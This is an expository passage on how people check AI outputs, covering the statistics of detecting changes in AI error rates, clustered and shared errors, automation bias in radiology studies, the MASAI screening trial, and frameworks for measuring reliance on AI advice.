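If an AI errs on a share p of its outputs, the chance of n flawless outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 100 flawless outputs, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 300, as high as 1%. The insurer's break-even error rate was 2.5%, so it would need about 120 flawless claims to be fairly confident that checking was no longer worthwhile.

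Those 120 claims have to be free of errors, which the checker can only confirm by checking each one properly. At an AI error rate of 5%, the best checking time was 3.5 minutes, which catches half of the errors. A checker working at that pace would need to check about 240 claims without finding an error to reach the same confidence.

Detecting a change is harder than establishing a clean record. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, perhaps because its supplier has updated it. A supervisor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise has to check about 150 outputs fully. If the supervisor instead tests for a rise after each check and stops once the evidence is strong enough, the average falls to roughly 100 when the rise is real. If the supervisor checks only one output in 20, 150 checks take 3,000 outputs, and by then the AI has made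 about 150 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

Changes are harder to notice when the AI is more reliable. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 1,600 checked outputs, which means 32,000 outputs in total if people check one in 20. Errors do less damage at these rates, but people justify checking so few outputs by an earlier measurement of the error rate, which may be very old by the time anyone can confirm that it still holds.

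### Sixty people and a slow decline

People don't usually run statistical tests on their colleagues or software. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well people notice a decline without such tests. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first got to know the aid over at least 60 screens. They then inspected another 100, checking each of the aid's verdicts and pressing a button if they thought its overall reliability had dropped. The aid started at 75% or 90% accuracy and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement.

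Tan and colleagues' fitted curves give the following chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 screens.

| Actual loss of accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues focus on the detection threshold, the loss of accuracy at which half of such reports would have come in. After 100 screens, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%, so it took a bigger decline to make people doubt the better aid. After 20 screens, the thresholds were about 18 and 16 points respectively, but these are extrapolations, since the largest loss anyone experienced was 10 points.

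A good track record seems to make people more cautious about reporting a decline, rather than worse at noticing one. The first row of the table shows that with the 75% aid, nearly a third of participants would report a decline that hadn't happened. If a report after a 5-point loss counts as a hit and a report after no loss as a false alarm, people were better at telling whether the 90% aid had changed (d′ is about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the 75% aid), but they also wanted more evidence before saying so (c is about 0.6, compared with 0).

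Sensitivity was better with the good aid because a fall from 90% to 85% accuracy raises the number of errors in 100 screens from 10 to 15, which stands out more than the other aid's rise from 25 to 30. Someone who knew the starting rate exactly and counted errors that occurred at random would have a d′ of about 1.5 for the good aid and 1.1 for the other. By that standard, the participants look surprisingly competent, but the comparison is rough because the experiment may have spread its errors more evenly than chance would.

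Their caution with the 90% aid is harder to defend given the odds in the experiment. The aid got worse in eight of the 12 scenarios, so if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, people should have leaned towards reporting. But nothing suggests they knew those odds, and outside a laboratory a reliable product probably doesn't get worse two times out of three.

The participants also had an advantage that few supervisors of reliable AI have. They checked every verdict, and even the good aid made ten errors in 100 screens that they could learn from. A supervisor who checked one output in 20 would need 2,000 outputs to check 100.

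### Checks as information

A check can catch an error in the item at hand, and it also provides information about the AI. The one-off calculation of the best checking time includes only the first benefit, so a careful person who relies on it can get stuck with a false belief about the AI.

When people learn only from their own checks, excessive trust in the AI can last indefinitely, while excessive distrust tends to wear off. An insurance checker who believes that the AI errs on 2% of claims will check nothing, because that is below the break-even rate. If the true rate is 10%, the insurer keeps losing about $8 per claim compared with the best amount of checking, because the checker never sees the errors that would change their mind. A checker who believes the rate is 10% when it is 2% will spend seven minutes on each claim, find few errors, and cut back.

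Complaints from outside may prompt people to check the AI more closely, but they are a biased sample of its errors. Customers complain when the insurer pays them too little, but rarely when it pays them too much.

De Véricourt and Gürkan analysed a related problem in 2023. In their model, a person supervises a machine over many decisions, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. According to Bauer's summary in *The Institutional Window* (2026), the supervisor may never learn whether the machine is the better judge. More experience doesn't necessarily fix this, because the supervisor's own decisions determine which outcomes they see.

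The solution is to check some claims to learn the AI's error rate. Suppose the insurer has just bought an AI, thinks an error rate of 1% is as likely as one of 10%, and has 10,000 claims to come. If the checker assumes the average rate, 5.5%, the best checking time is 3.9 minutes and the expected cost is $8.94 per claim. If the checker knew the true rate, they would check for 6.9 minutes at 10% and not at all at 1%, and the expected cost would be $6.97 per claim. Knowing the rate is therefore worth about $2 per claim, or nearly $20,000 in total.

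Finding out the error rate is cheap by comparison. A checker who spends fifteen minutes on each claim catches 95% of errors, and checking 50 claims this way costs $750. The check should turn up about five errors if the rate is 10% and usually none or one if it is 1%. If the checker concludes that the rate is 10% after finding two or more errors, and 1% otherwise, the conclusion will be wrong less than one time in ten, whichever rate is true.

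The same 50 checks would be nearly worthless on the last 50 claims, because no claims would remain where the checker could use what they had learned. So if the AI never changes, a checker should start thoroughly and then cut back, possibly to zero.

If the AI can change, the lesson goes out of date and some checking has to continue. The square-root reasoning from the gap between looks also gives a rough figure for how much. Suppose an uncaught error now costs $100, so that an error rate of 5% is exactly at the break-even point and the one-off model recommends no checking. About once every 20,000 claims, the error rate doubles to 10% and stays there until someone notices and has the AI repaired. The insurer audits a random share of claims thoroughly. The best share is

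a* = √(mℓ/(KN))

where m is the number of audits it takes to notice the change, ℓ is the extra loss per claim until then, K is the cost of an audit, and N is the average number of claims between changes. With m = 150, ℓ = $5, K = $15 and N = 20,000, the insurer should audit one claim in 20. This costs 75 cents per claim in audits and another 75 cents in losses before it notices each change. If the AI changed only a quarter as often, the insurer should audit one claim in 40, and it would take 6,000 claims to notice a change instead of 3,000.

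The audited claims have to be a random sample. A checker who opens only the claims that look odd may catch more errors per hour, but can't infer the overall error rate from those claims and won't notice if the AI starts making mistakes that look ordinary.

Checks made for information also tempt people to loaf, because every colleague who relies on the AI benefits from what one checker learns, but only that checker spends the 15 minutes. Each of them can reasonably hope that somebody else will do the check. A checker who skips routine reviews of a reliable AI may be doing what the insurer would want, but may still be loafing if they also skip the random audits.

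### Staying able to check

Checking less can also make people worse at checking. Bauer cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures. After they began using AI in some examinations, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. Other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the decline, and the study now carries a correction.

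Bauer's own model gives the share of cases that people must work through themselves, instead of approving the AI's answer, to keep their skill constant:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, γ is how fast skill fades, and φ is how much people learn from a failure. The required share rises as π falls, because people have fewer failures to learn from. With Bauer's values, the share is 75% in software development, where the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where it fails 10% of the time. If the failure rate in software fell to 3% and nothing else changed, developers would have to work through about 97% of cases themselves, which would leave little reason to buy the AI.

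The exact percentages mean little because Bauer chose values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from people's performance. Bauer also assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures, although a radiologist surely learns something from reading a scan that the AI got right. If people also learn from ordinary cases, the required share might not have to rise so steeply, or at all.

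The more modest point, that skill depends on use, still affects how much checking is worthwhile. The earlier calculation treated the checker's speed at finding errors, α, as fixed. Suppose the insurer's checker is out of practice and α has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. If an uncaught error again costs $200, the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 5%. At an AI error rate of 4%, checking used to be worth the time, but now it isn't. The checker is right to stop at their current speed, but they may have slowed down because they sensibly checked less in the years before.

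## Errors that reliable AI leaves uncaught

The best checking time for insurance claims was calculated as if the AI were equally likely to be wrong about any of them. But most systems are much better at some cases than others. A checker who knows the AI's average error rate and puts in the effort it justifies can still spend most of that effort on cases with few errors. Some cases are also hard for both the AI and the checker, so checking catches fewer errors than the checker's usual hit rate would suggest.

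### When errors cluster

Suppose the AI assesses 1,000 claims, of which 900 are routine and 100 are unusual, perhaps because the accident happened abroad. It gets 1% of the routine claims and 40% of the unusual ones wrong. That makes 9 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, an overall error rate of 4.9%. As before, an uncaught error costs $200, a minute of checking costs $1, and α is 0.2.

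At an error rate of 4.9%, the best checking time is about 3.4 minutes per claim. The table compares a checker who spends that long on every claim with one who checks only the unusual claims, spending 13.9 minutes on each because a 40% error rate justifies it.

| Checking | Total minutes | Routine errors left | Unusual errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 40 | $9,800 |
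| Every claim equally | 3,360 | 4.6 | 20.4 | $8,360 |
| Unusual claims only | 1,390 | 9 | 2.5 | $3,690 |

The second checker works less than half as long and leaves fewer than half as many errors. The first takes about 3,030 minutes to check the routine claims and catches four or five errors, which is more than 11 hours per error. On the unusual claims, the first checker finds an error every 17 minutes but stops after 3.4 minutes per claim, when many errors remain.

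The first checker's problem is that they spread their effort evenly, and pressing them to work harder on everything would only add to that effort. A manager who looked at the logs might still prefer the first checker, because the second leaves nine in ten claims unopened.

Sorting the claims doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Say the checker recognises only 80 of the 100 unusual claims and mistakes 90 routine ones for unusual. Checking those 170 claims for about 10 minutes each, the optimal time, brings the total cost to $5,810. That is much more than with perfect sorting, but still $2,550 less than when all claims are treated alike.

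If the AI improves only on routine claims, a checker who decides how long to spend on each claim from the AI's average error rate will miss more errors in the unusual ones. If the routine error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls to about 4.1% and the checker cuts the time per claim to 2.5 minutes. The AI's error rate on unusual claims hasn't changed, but the checker now misses about 24 of those errors, up from 20.

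Checking can look worthless if you use only the average error rate. If only 30 of the 1,000 claims were unusual, the average error rate would be 2.2%, below the break-even rate of 2.5%. A checker who stopped for that reason would miss all 12 errors in the unusual claims. Checking just those 30 would take about 420 minutes and save $2,250.

Losses can cluster in certain claims, just as errors can. Suppose the insurer also handles some large commercial claims. The AI errs on only 0.5% of them, but an uncaught error costs $20,000. A checker who sorted claims by error rate alone would skip these, though each is worth 15 minutes of checking. Experience is unlikely to correct this mistake, because someone who checked 100 of these claims perfectly would have a 61% chance of finding no errors and could easily conclude that they were wasting their time.

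### Finding the hard cases

The checker in the example knew which claims were difficult for the AI. In practice, people may have to find this out, and they don't necessarily check more where the AI is weaker. Huang and colleagues cite research in which workers relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them. That can be sensible if the workers' own accuracy falls even further on those tasks, but otherwise they are deferring to the AI on the wrong tasks.

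Once somebody suspects that a type of claim is difficult, they can test the suspicion cheaply. If the AI errs on 40% of unusual claims, ten of them will contain four errors on average, with only a 0.6% chance of containing none. Checking ten claims thoroughly, at 15 minutes each, costs $150, while sorting the claims correctly saves more than $4,600 on every 1,000. Thinking of the right category to test is harder, because a random audit of 50 claims would include only about five unusual ones, and they wouldn't be labeled as unusual.

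The AI's own confidence can help identify which of its judgments people should check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared its verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of online participants working without AI was correct for 80.6%.

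Jain and colleagues then used the human verdict only for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, and people judged 71.3% correctly. The combination judged 89.3% of all the sentences correctly, better than either alone, and used human verdicts for only 15% of them. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

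The overall figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and people on about 82%, so replacing its verdicts with theirs would have added more errors than it removed.

More than half of the AI's errors, about 125 of 236, were in sentences it was more confident about, which no person would have seen. Roughly one in 13 of those sentences contained an error. Checking them would help only if the checker were better than these participants at spotting errors or had some other clue about where to look.

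### Errors that both miss

Even a checker who looks in the right place may find the same cases difficult that the AI did. The chance that an error gets past both of them is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

The person's usual miss rate can serve as the second factor only if the defects the AI misses are no harder for the person than any others. In the factory, the AI misses 5% of defects and a person working alone misses 20%, so the two together would then miss 1%.

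Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 defects are plain and 10 are faint.

| Type of defect | Number | Missed by the AI | Missed by a person working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 1 | 12 |
| Faint | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, but four of the five defects left for the checker are now faint. The checker misses 80% of faint defects and 13% of plain ones, so on average they miss 3.3 of the five, instead of one. Their hit rate falls from 80% when working alone to 33% after the AI, although they look just as carefully and demand no more evidence.

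The hit rate can therefore drop simply because the AI has taken the easy cases. The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* avoided this problem by comparing how many of the same five defects people found with and without the robot. A manager who compares a checker's results before and after the AI arrived may be comparing easier cases with harder ones.

Some of this shared difficulty appears in Jain and colleagues' data. In a later round of new judgements on the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw nothing from the AI correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences it had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Asking people helped because they were still right about most of the sentences the AI had misjudged.

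When the remaining errors are hard for the checker to spot, more time on the same kind of inspection may not help much. In the factory, the checker would now find one defect for every 516 unflagged boards instead of one for every 215. An electrical test that detects hairline cracks, however faint they look, could be more useful than another inspector.

The same reasoning applies to having a second AI check the first. Suppose each gets 5% of insurance claims wrong, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both get 0.25% of claims wrong. They agree on 90.5% of all claims, and only 0.3% of those are wrong, so the insurer could safely stop checking them.

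Now suppose the second AI errs on 60% of the claims that the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong about 3% of claims. They agree on 96% of claims, and 3.1% of those are wrong. That is above the insurer's break-even rate, so these claims are worth checking after all, even though the agreement rate looks like an improvement. The insurer can't tell from the AIs' agreement which situation it is in, so it has to test both AIs on claims whose correct answers it knows.

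A second opinion from the same model can repeat many of the first one's errors. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and used the most common verdict. If 50 independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be wrong well under 1% of the time. The AI's majority was wrong 12.3% of the time, and in more than half of those cases over 62% of the usable runs had agreed on the wrong verdict. Separately trained models may share fewer errors, but a different brand name doesn't guarantee this.

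Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams distinguishes between errors in a legal document, such as an invented case, and omissions, such as a binding precedent that the AI never found. A lawyer can look up every cited case, and good software exists for this. But nothing in the document indicates that a precedent is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by repeating the research that the AI was supposed to save. Williams reports that one New York judge considers the neglect of controlling appeal-court decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

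In the insurance model, this means that α is zero for some errors, however well the checker reads. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of claims, but half of its errors are omissions that its report doesn't reveal. A checker who doesn't know this will spend 6.9 minutes on each report and expect to leave 2.5% of claims wrong, but 6.25% will be wrong, mostly because of omissions. The visible errors justify only 3.5 minutes, and the checker might have achieved more by using the rest of the time to work through a few files from scratch.

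### When the AI's answer influences the checker

An AI can also make an error harder to catch by giving the checker a reason to overlook it. Measuring this effect requires comparing how people judge the same cases with and without the AI's answer.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later, they judged the same ones with a commercial AI that outlined suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The readers caught a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

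When readers saw the AI's verdict, the share of its missed cancers that they also missed rose from 29% to 61%. This share is the second factor in the formula for joint misses. The 29% reflects how hard these cancers were for people to spot, and the increase appears to come from seeing the AI's verdict. Eye-tracking suggests that the readers also searched a little less actively. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI's verdict. This drop is small compared with the fall in the share of cancers they caught, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

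The AI may not be responsible for the whole effect. The test also included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. The readers' median false alarm rate on these cases fell from 79% without the AI to 61% with it, although its marks would be expected to cause more false alarms. The AI's scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with marks that scored 35% and 10%, where the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. But the readers may also have been stricter the second time for another reason, such as having seen the images before. Every reader worked alone first and with the AI second, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

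The AI's negative verdicts were also much less reliable in the test than they would be in a clinic. The AI gave a negative verdict in 20 of the 60 cases, and 14 of those 20 women had cancer. In ordinary screening, cancer is rare among women whose mammograms an AI finds unremarkable. Readers who brought their usual expectations to the test would have trusted the negative verdicts far too much, though the same trust might be reasonable in their normal work.

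A better-known experiment found even larger differences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

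| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggested rating was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled when the suggested rating was too high.

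The researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the 12 cases may have been difficult anyway, so the gap between the two columns isn't a direct measure of the AI's influence. The review *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the AI was simulated, so the results concern how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, rather than to a particular product.

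The radiologists also had little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Ten correct suggestions in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and the rate in the next 40 cases was 30%. A radiologist who understood this would have been cautious, but it was also reasonable to assume that a hospital wouldn't introduce a system that was wrong nearly a third of the time.

The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they also rejected enough of the right ones to do worse than if they had copied every suggestion. Copying would have got 70% of the 40 cases right. According to the table, the inexperienced group got about 62% right, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Telling the first two groups to trust the AI less would have helped them reject wrong suggestions, but it would probably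 also have led them to reject more right ones.

Experience made a clearer difference in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without an AI's marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of ratings, down from 63% without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition. A false mark may also be easier to catch than a missing one, because it gives the reader a specific place to examine.

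Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's output mislead people. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts were right about 84–86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than those working alone.

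People who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate when the AI was right (79.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Showing checkers a relevant quotation saves them work without giving them a conclusion. When the researchers collected more judgements made with this help and again used them only for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

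By a third round, participants had more practice and were better at the task on their own, and the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences than giving them no help.

### Fewer readings, more cancers found

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested reduced checking by randomly assigning 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

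The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The 7.2% of scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and almost all the others went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the scan first and switch the marks on at the end.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
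|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But a count of cancers found at screening leaves out those everyone missed, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

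Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under the old one. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises the 12% drop in interval cancers. That is correct as a count, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

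Radiologists found 80.5% of all known cancers at screening in the AI group and 73.8% in the group screened by the standard procedure. This is encouraging, but a screening programme can raise that share by finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. The two groups were nearly the same size, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other had 355. The standard procedure would probably have found many of the additional cancers in a later round. Hernström and colleagues found only three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, in each group.

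Even with a good average, errors could still cluster in one type of cancer. With the AI, radiologists found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without it). These can be hard to see on a mammogram and more often appear between screenings. The difference may be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier research that doesn't support the idea that AI gives these cancers low scores. Hospitals using the system should still keep monitoring how many of these cancers they find.

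In MASAI, the radiologists did fewer readings but also had the AI's scores and marks, which may have helped them find cancers. The trial therefore supports the whole procedure, and can't show that dropping the second reading would be safe without the AI's help. A radiologist still read every scan, and they didn't defer to the AI automatically, since only 38.9% of the cases it put in its highest risk category, the top 1.2%, led to further tests.

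Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI score, hoping for a "beneficial bias" with fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. This is Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion in practice. Taib and colleagues saw much the same influence as a danger. In their test, most of the women with a negative AI verdict had cancer. In MASAI, fewer than 9 in 1,000 scans with scores below 10 would have had a known cancer, even if every known cancer in the AI group had been among them. A reader who becomes more reluctant to suspect cancer after a low score will therefore miss many cancers in a setting like Taib's test but few in one like MASAI.

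Other researchers have proposed going further by sending radiologists only the scans that an AI considers high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that applied this rule to 30,724 old three-dimensional mammograms. The rule could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If each scan would otherwise be read twice, a cut that large would leave at least four scans in ten without any human reader. Because the scans were old, the study couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the high-risk ones.

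Some of the saved time could go to women whose cancers a mammogram is most likely to miss. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used an AI to identify women at high risk after a clear mammogram, and compared those who had an additional MRI with those who didn't. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results for 1,315 women over 27 months. Without the MRI, 26.1 women per 1,000 had either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. With it, 4.8 per 1,000 did. Only about 20 women in the trial had such cancers, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

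Choosing women by their predicted risk, instead of by breast density alone, seems to have mattered a great deal. The additional MRI scans prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI, which selected women this way, compared with 4.1 in DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. The trials differed in other ways, but selection probably explains part of the gap. MRI also produces a different kind of image, so it can reveal a cancer that another careful reading of the same mammogram would have missed.

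## Measuring reliance against a rational benchmark

When a radiologist misses a cancer because an AI missed it first, most researchers would say the radiologist relied on the AI too much. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance in the usual way, as following an AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct. Accepting wrong advice then counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.

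### Judging by hindsight

Nobody could meet this standard without already knowing the right answers. Suppose a checker at the insurer decides whether to pay each of 1,000 claims, sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. The checker's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation on 200 claims. Because the only options are to pay or to refuse, one of them must be right about each disputed claim. Of these claims, 160 are routine, and the AI is right about 80% of them. The other 40 involve accidents abroad, and the AI is right about only 20% of those.

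A rational checker who knows these odds, and has nothing else to go on, follows the AI on the routine claims and their own judgement on the foreign ones. They will be right about 160 of the 200 claims. They will also accept 32 of the AI's 64 wrong recommendations, so by the usual definition they over-rely on it in half the cases where it errs. But those 32 look just like the 128 correct recommendations on routine claims, so the checker could avoid them only by rejecting the correct ones too.

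Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition also leads researchers to contradict themselves. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have done better by copying the AI, so they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, so they also seem to rely on it too much. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, for example, the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, yet about ten of their 15 or so mistakes came from accepting a wrong one.

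The usual definition also treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI when it has a 49% chance of being right and the checker has a 51% chance is hardly a mistake, while following it when the chances are 5% and 95% is a serious one. If the AI turns out to be wrong, both count equally as over-reliance.

Fok and Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, call this kind of assessment "outcome-graded". They contrast it with "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better when the decision was made. Counts of accepted and rejected advice still give the hit rate and false alarm rate for AI errors, but they don't show whether the person could have chosen better with the information they had.

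### Two ways to lose

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first judgement and the AI's recommendation. This decision-maker knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in such a case, and chooses between their answers.

The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The *rational benchmark* is the score from choosing the better judgement in each case, and the appropriate reliance level is the one that results from choosing this way. In the example, the baseline is 136 correct decisions on the disputed claims, the benchmark is 160, and the appropriate reliance level is 80%.

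A checker who falls short of the benchmark may follow the AI too often or too seldom, which causes *reliance loss*, or follow it on the wrong cases, which causes *discrimination loss*:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Here R is the benchmark, R₀ is the baseline and B is the checker's actual score. Rₘ is the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as this checker does. Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what the person and the AI could gain by combining their judgements.

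Greta, Luis and Amir each review the 200 disputed claims. Greta follows the AI on all the routine claims and half of the foreign ones. Luis and Amir each follow it on 150 routine claims, but Luis follows it on 10 foreign claims and Amir on 20.

| Checker | Reliance level | Correct decisions | Wrong advice accepted, of 64 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 160 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
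| Greta | 90% | 148 | 48 | 50% | 0 |
| Luis | 80% | 148 | 38 | 0 | 50% |
| Amir | 85% | 142 | 46 | 25% | 50% |

Amir follows the AI on 170 claims. The best way to follow it that often would be to follow it on all 160 routine claims and 10 foreign ones, which would give 154 correct decisions. He loses 6 correct decisions by following the AI too often and another 12 by following it on the wrong claims.

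Greta and Luis get the same number of claims right but need different help. Greta should follow the AI less often. Luis already follows it the right number of times, so advice to trust it more or less wouldn't help him. He needs to get better at recognising the claims it is likely to get wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that two groups can be equally accurate for different reasons. In their framework, the gain over the AI alone is the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones. Greta overrides the AI 20 times and is right 16 times, while Luis overrides it 40 times and is right 26 times. Both make 12 more correct decisions than the AI alone would, although both accept more than half of its wrong advice.

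### Where the likeness to signal detection ends

Reliance loss resembles the loss from a badly placed criterion in signal detection theory, and discrimination loss resembles the loss from low sensitivity (d′). If the signal is an AI error, a checker who rarely overrides the AI has a high criterion, and one who overrides it in the wrong cases has a low d′.

But the ideal criterion depends on the checker's own sensitivity, while the appropriate reliance level does not. Suppose a new checker can't tell routine claims from foreign ones, so the best they can do is follow the AI every time and get 136 right. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity is zero and their criterion is ideal. Guo and colleagues' formulas give the opposite diagnosis, with a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss, because the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only 80% of the time. If a manager persuaded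 this checker to follow the AI on a random 80% of disputed claims, the reliance loss would disappear, but the checker would get only about 122 right.

So a reliance loss doesn't prove that someone has the wrong attitude to the AI. They may be relying on it as well as they can, given their poor ability to tell its good advice from its bad. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

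Reliance and discrimination losses also depend on what each decision is worth, whereas d′ stays the same when the stakes change. The reliance level covers only cases where the checker and the AI initially disagree. If both start with the same mistake, the reliance level excludes it, but a signal detection analysis of the AI's errors would count it as a miss.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten the participants' results under every form of assistance. Even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human judgements, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Showing people the AI's accuracy led to better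 decisions than highlighting words in the review. Reliance loss was similar in both cases, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy figure. This is a little surprising, because one overall figure doesn't show which reviews the AI got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of its answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have done little good.

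In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. According to Guo and colleagues, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different benchmark and report the opposite difference in reliance loss, yet they present it as confirmation, so this result is uncertain.

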